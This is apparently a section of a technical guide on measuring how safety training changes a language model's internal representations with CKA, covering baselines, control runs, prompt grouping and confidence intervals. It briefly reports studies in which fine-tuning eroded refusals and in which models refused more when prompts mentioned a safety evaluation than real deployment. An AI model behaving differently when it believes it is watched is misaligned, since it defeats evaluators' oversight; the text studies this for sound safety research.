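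Two models can be similar under CKA and still answer differently because CKA compares how each model arranges a whole set of prompts, while an answer can depend on a small difference within one prompt's representation. Both models may place chemistry questions far from history questions, and long prompts far from short ones, yet choose different options for the same chemistry question. The 14 models solved between 24.5% and 70.9% of the problems.

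Usama and Chang also trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time on the second model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. They conclude that the models share information about correctness without using it. The evidence for that is weak, since the classifier was barely better than guessing and a model may also encode the same information in other directions.

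Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other altered versions with mostly the same words, then measured how far the agreement fell. Changes to logical scope, such as from "not all the guests left" to "all the guests did not leave", reduced it most. Changes to who did what to whom reduced it much less. Two models can therefore agree closely on ordinary text even though the score barely changes when swapping who did what to whom reverses a sentence's meaning.

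Two networks can also behave identically but score as different. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network the same. If the layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, CKA between the original and altered layers is only 0.20. Armenta tested changes of this kind on pretrained image networks, and none of the eight similarity measures that returned a value scored the two versions as identical.

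## How to compare a model before and after safety training

Suppose a developer trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests and wants to know whether this changed how the model represents those requests. The comparison below uses invented scores for illustration. It covers 200 harmful requests, five on each of 40 topics, and one layer of 4,096 units. On these requests, the layer's effective dimension is 60 both before and after training. The chance baseline of plug-in CKA is then 60/199, or about 0.30, and debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about 0.007 over shuffles.

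The safety-trained model has a debiased CKA of 0.91 with the original, which is 128 standard deviations above chance. We can't learn anything about the training from this, because the safety-trained model started from the original's weights. Even models with no common origin score above chance. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, and every pair's real score was higher than all of its shuffled scores.

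The developer needs a high reference score from two models that count as equivalent. A model compared with itself scores exactly 1, but almost any further training lowers the score a little. So the developer also trains a control from the original model, using the same recipe and number of steps but ordinary conversations instead of the safety examples. If the control refuses as often as the original, the similarity score between the two is a reasonable ceiling.

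| Compared with the original model | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.979 | 0.97 |
| Safety-trained model | 0.937 | 0.91 |
| Either model, prompts shuffled | 0.30 | 0 |

Safety training moved the representation three times as far from the original as ordinary training did (0.09 below a perfect score, compared with 0.03).

### How upward bias can hide the change

With a baseline of 0.30, plug-in CKA shows only 70% of each distance from 1, so the gap between the control and the safety-trained model shrinks from 0.06 to 0.042.

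The bias is more misleading when the two scores being compared come from different numbers of prompts. For normally distributed activations, an effective dimension of 60 on 200 prompts corresponds to about 86 with unlimited prompts, and the baseline for n prompts is 86/(n + 86). If the developer has 200 ordinary prompts but only 40 harmful ones, the baseline is 0.30 for the ordinary set and 0.68 for the harmful set. True similarities of 0.97 on the ordinary prompts and 0.91 on the harmful ones then give plug-in scores of 0.979 and 0.971. These scores make the training seem to have affected both kinds of prompt about equally, even though the true similarity is lower on the harmful prompts.

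Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, compared models before and after training that weakened safety instead of adding it. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion-parameter model. For each layer, they computed plug-in CKA between the original and fine-tuned models separately on 300 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts, then divided 1 − CKA for the harmful prompts by 1 − CKA for the ordinary ones. This ratio peaked at 2.27 in the smaller model, where CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on ordinary ones, and at 1.50 in the larger model.

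Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal baselines. If the harmful set had an effective dimension of 40 and the ordinary set 100, the baselines would be 0.13 and 0.33, and equal real changes would give a ratio of 1.3. That could explain much of the larger model's peak, where the ratio ranged from 1.25 to 1.50 over five layers. For bias alone to produce the smaller model's ratio of 2.27, the ordinary prompts would need an effective dimension of at least 167. Other language models show only 50 or so on 200 prompts, so the smaller model's result is probably real.

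### Claim, layer and preprocessing

The developer should write down the claim before computing any scores. For example, the claim could be that safety training changed the similarities among harmful requests at layer 20 more than the same amount of ordinary training did.

The original and trained models share their units, so a researcher can also compare their activations directly. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both CKA and the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for each input. If training only rotated the representation, the cosine would fall while CKA stayed at 1. A classifier trained on the original activations could then stop working, so a developer who uses one to monitor the model may need the direct comparison.

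Late layers change most in many kinds of fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found this in all four models and every task it tested. In the smaller model of Zhu and colleagues, CKA on harmful prompts fell from 0.999 in the first layer to 0.459 in the last, but on ordinary prompts it fell almost as low, to 0.472. A large change in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that safety training acted specifically on that layer.

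A developer who has no reason to prefer a layer can choose one using half of the topics and measure the change on the other half. Choosing the layer with the highest ratio is risky in early layers, where both distances are tiny. In layer 2 of the same model, scores of 0.989 and 0.995 gave a ratio of 2.17.

The choice of token also matters. In five models, Lee and colleagues found that harmful and ordinary prompts were hard to tell apart at the first token but easy at the last token or after averaging over all tokens. Both models should receive the same text, including any chat formatting, and any cut-off for large activations should follow the same rule in both.

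### Estimator, null and ceiling

Debiased CKA suits this comparison, but shuffling the prompts is still a useful check on the code. If the shuffled scores don't average zero, the calculation contains an error.

The ceiling is harder to set because some obvious reference pairs, such as two models safety-trained with different seeds, are too lenient. The quantity 1 − CKA equals half the squared distance between the two tables of similarities after each table is scaled to length 1, and squared distances add when changes are independent. If training only pushed the model in random directions, 1 − CKA would therefore be about twice as large between two runs as between either run and the original. A real change of moderate size could then fall within the difference between seeds. The networks with different seeds that Ding and colleagues used as a yardstick would be even more lenient, since networks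 trained from scratch differ far more than a model and its fine-tuned copy.

One control run is not enough, because results vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed, and benchmark scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. CKA may vary more or less than that, and measuring its variation requires more than one control run.

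With several runs of each kind, the developer can test the claim by shuffling the labels "safety" and "control" among the runs. Four runs of each kind can be labeled in 70 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With three of each, it is 1/20, or 0.05. A developer with only one safety-trained model can describe how that model changed, but can't establish what the recipe usually does.

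### Which prompts, and how many

A similarity score averaged over ordinary traffic can miss a change confined to harmful requests. Suppose 1% of the prompts are harmful, and training completely rearranges their representations but leaves the rest unchanged. About 98% of prompt pairs (0.99²) are unaffected, so CKA is still about 0.98, above the control's 0.97. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 200 contains no harmful requests 82% of the time.

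The harmful requests therefore need their own set and their own score. Pooling them in equal numbers with ordinary prompts would also inflate the score if both models separate the two kinds of prompt, as they probably do. If the difference between the two kinds accounts for half of the variance in each model and 60 other directions share the rest equally, two models with nothing else in common would still score 0.98.

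Testing ordinary prompts as well shows whether a change is specific to harmful ones. Lee and colleagues matched 500 harmful requests with 500 benign ones by token count, so that length could not explain the difference. It would also help to include harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. If their representations change as much as those of harmful requests, the model may be responding to the wording.

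The text around a request can also affect the comparison, so a similarity score measured with one framing may not hold for another. In a pilot comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that training raised refusals by 33.6 percentage points when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation, but by 18.6 points when it described real deployment.

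*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) computed CKA at every layer on 150 prompts, then repeated the analysis with paraphrases and with three fine-tuning seeds. The pattern across layers correlated at 0.99 each time. This check makes the location of the change more credible but not its size, because a chance baseline shared by all the runs would leave the correlation high.

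A pilot study can show how many prompts are needed. Suppose the gap between the control and the safety-trained model has a standard error of 0.012 with 40 topics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02 at the 5% level, the developer needs a standard error of about 0.007, which takes around 113 topics. Adding more requests on the same 40 topics would help less.

### Prompts that belong together

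Using every token as a separate row makes a dataset look much larger than it is. With 30 tokens per prompt, the 200 prompts become 6,000 rows, and shuffling those rows individually gives debiased CKA a standard deviation of 0.00024 instead of 0.007. Tokens from the same prompt resemble each other in both models, so 0.00024 is far too small. The simplest fix is to keep one row per prompt, either the last token or the average over tokens.

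Templates cause the same difficulty and can also bring back the bias. Suppose the 200 prompts were 40 templates, each in five nearly identical versions. Debiased CKA still includes each prompt's comparisons with its four near-copies. Two models that represent the templates in unrelated ways, with an effective dimension of 86, would have a debiased CKA of about 0.64.

In the illustration, the five requests on a topic differ from one another, so the effect should be smaller. The developer can check this by leaving out all comparisons within a topic. To find the chance level for unrelated topics, the developer should move each topic's five requests together in every shuffle.

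Resampling has to keep the same groups together. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) kept the upright and inverted versions of each face together. *SPARC* (2026) resampled images along with all their captions and recomputed the entire statistic each time. The researchers had to specify which captions belonged to which image, because the bootstrap function in the SciPy software library does not detect this grouping from a flat list.

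### Intervals and where they fail

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, and recomputing the score. Some prompts then appear more than once in a draw, which is a serious problem for debiased CKA. The debiased estimate of HSIC is correct on average for the population from which the prompts are drawn. In a bootstrap, that population is the 200 original prompts, and its HSIC is the plug-in value. In the illustration, the resampled scores therefore centre near 0.94 although the estimate is 0.91, and the bootstrap interval may not contain the estimate.

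Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, avoid this problem for RSA by leaving out comparisons between copies of the same input. Their simulations confirm that this gives a good estimate of the variance. Another solution is the jackknife, which creates no copies. It leaves out one of the G topics at a time and recomputes the score θ_g:

standard error² = ((G − 1)/G) · Σ(θ_g − average θ)²

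The developer wants to measure the gap between two scores, so θ should be that gap, with the same topic left out of both comparisons. A topic that lowers both scores then has little effect on the gap. If each score has a standard error of 0.02 and the two correlate at 0.9, the gap has a standard error of 0.009, whereas treating them as independent would give 0.028. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used the same pairing in a bootstrap, with matching draws for both models.

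With the pilot's standard error of 0.012, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.06 is about 0.036 to 0.084. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of topics but not for variation between training runs.

Resampling both topics and runs at once overstates the uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues show that such a bootstrap counts the measurement noise three times. Their correction combines three variances, one from resampling each factor alone and one from resampling both:

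corrected variance = 2(variance over runs + variance over topics) − variance over both

With only four runs, any estimate of the variation between them will be rough.

Resampling is also unreliable when two models are unrelated or nearly identical. When they are unrelated, the influence of single prompts on HSIC largely vanishes, and the ordinary bootstrap does not reproduce the distribution of chance scores, although shuffling does. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap also fails for centered kernel distance when the true distance is at or near zero, as it is for nearly identical models. CKA has a related problem because it cannot exceed 1. An interval for two slightly different models will almost always lie below 1, however trivial the difference, so the developer should compare the score with the control runs instead.

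### Checking behaviour and what can be decoded

A change that matters for safety may hardly affect CKA. If 60 directions have equal variance and training completely replaces one of them, CKA falls by only 1/60, or 0.017, which is a smaller drop than the control training causes. The model's refusals might depend on that one direction. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), one model's debiased CKA stayed at 0.95 although its behaviour changed almost completely.

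The developer should therefore measure how often each model refuses harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. The developer can then use simple classifiers to test what information the layer still contains. Zhu and colleagues trained one to separate harmful from ordinary prompts, and it was still 98% accurate after fine-tuning. Another, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that knowledge. However, the fine-tuned models still refused about 75% to 80% of the requests, so a safer conclusion is only that a linear classifier could no longer predict which ones they would answer.

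They also analyzed individual prompts, which is not possible with a CKA score. Prompts whose activations had moved further from the direction associated with refusal tended to get more harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger one.

Interventions give stronger evidence. When Zhu and colleagues penalised movement along the refusal direction in the layers where their ratio peaked, the larger model's rate of harmful answers fell from 25% to 11%. The smaller model recovered only after they extended the penalty from 7 layers to 14, so the layers identified with CKA were only part of the useful region.

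### What a paper should report

- The exact claim, and whether the researchers chose the layer before seeing the scores.
- The number and sources of the prompts, how they group by topic or template, and separate scores for harmful and ordinary ones.
- The text format, token position, preprocessing and CKA estimator.
- The width and effective dimension of each layer, with the average score after shuffling.
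- The score of the control, how its training differed, and the number of runs of each kind.
- An interval for the gap between the control and the safety-trained model, with the unit of resampling.
- Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, and the accuracy of any classifier next to that of always guessing the commoner answer.
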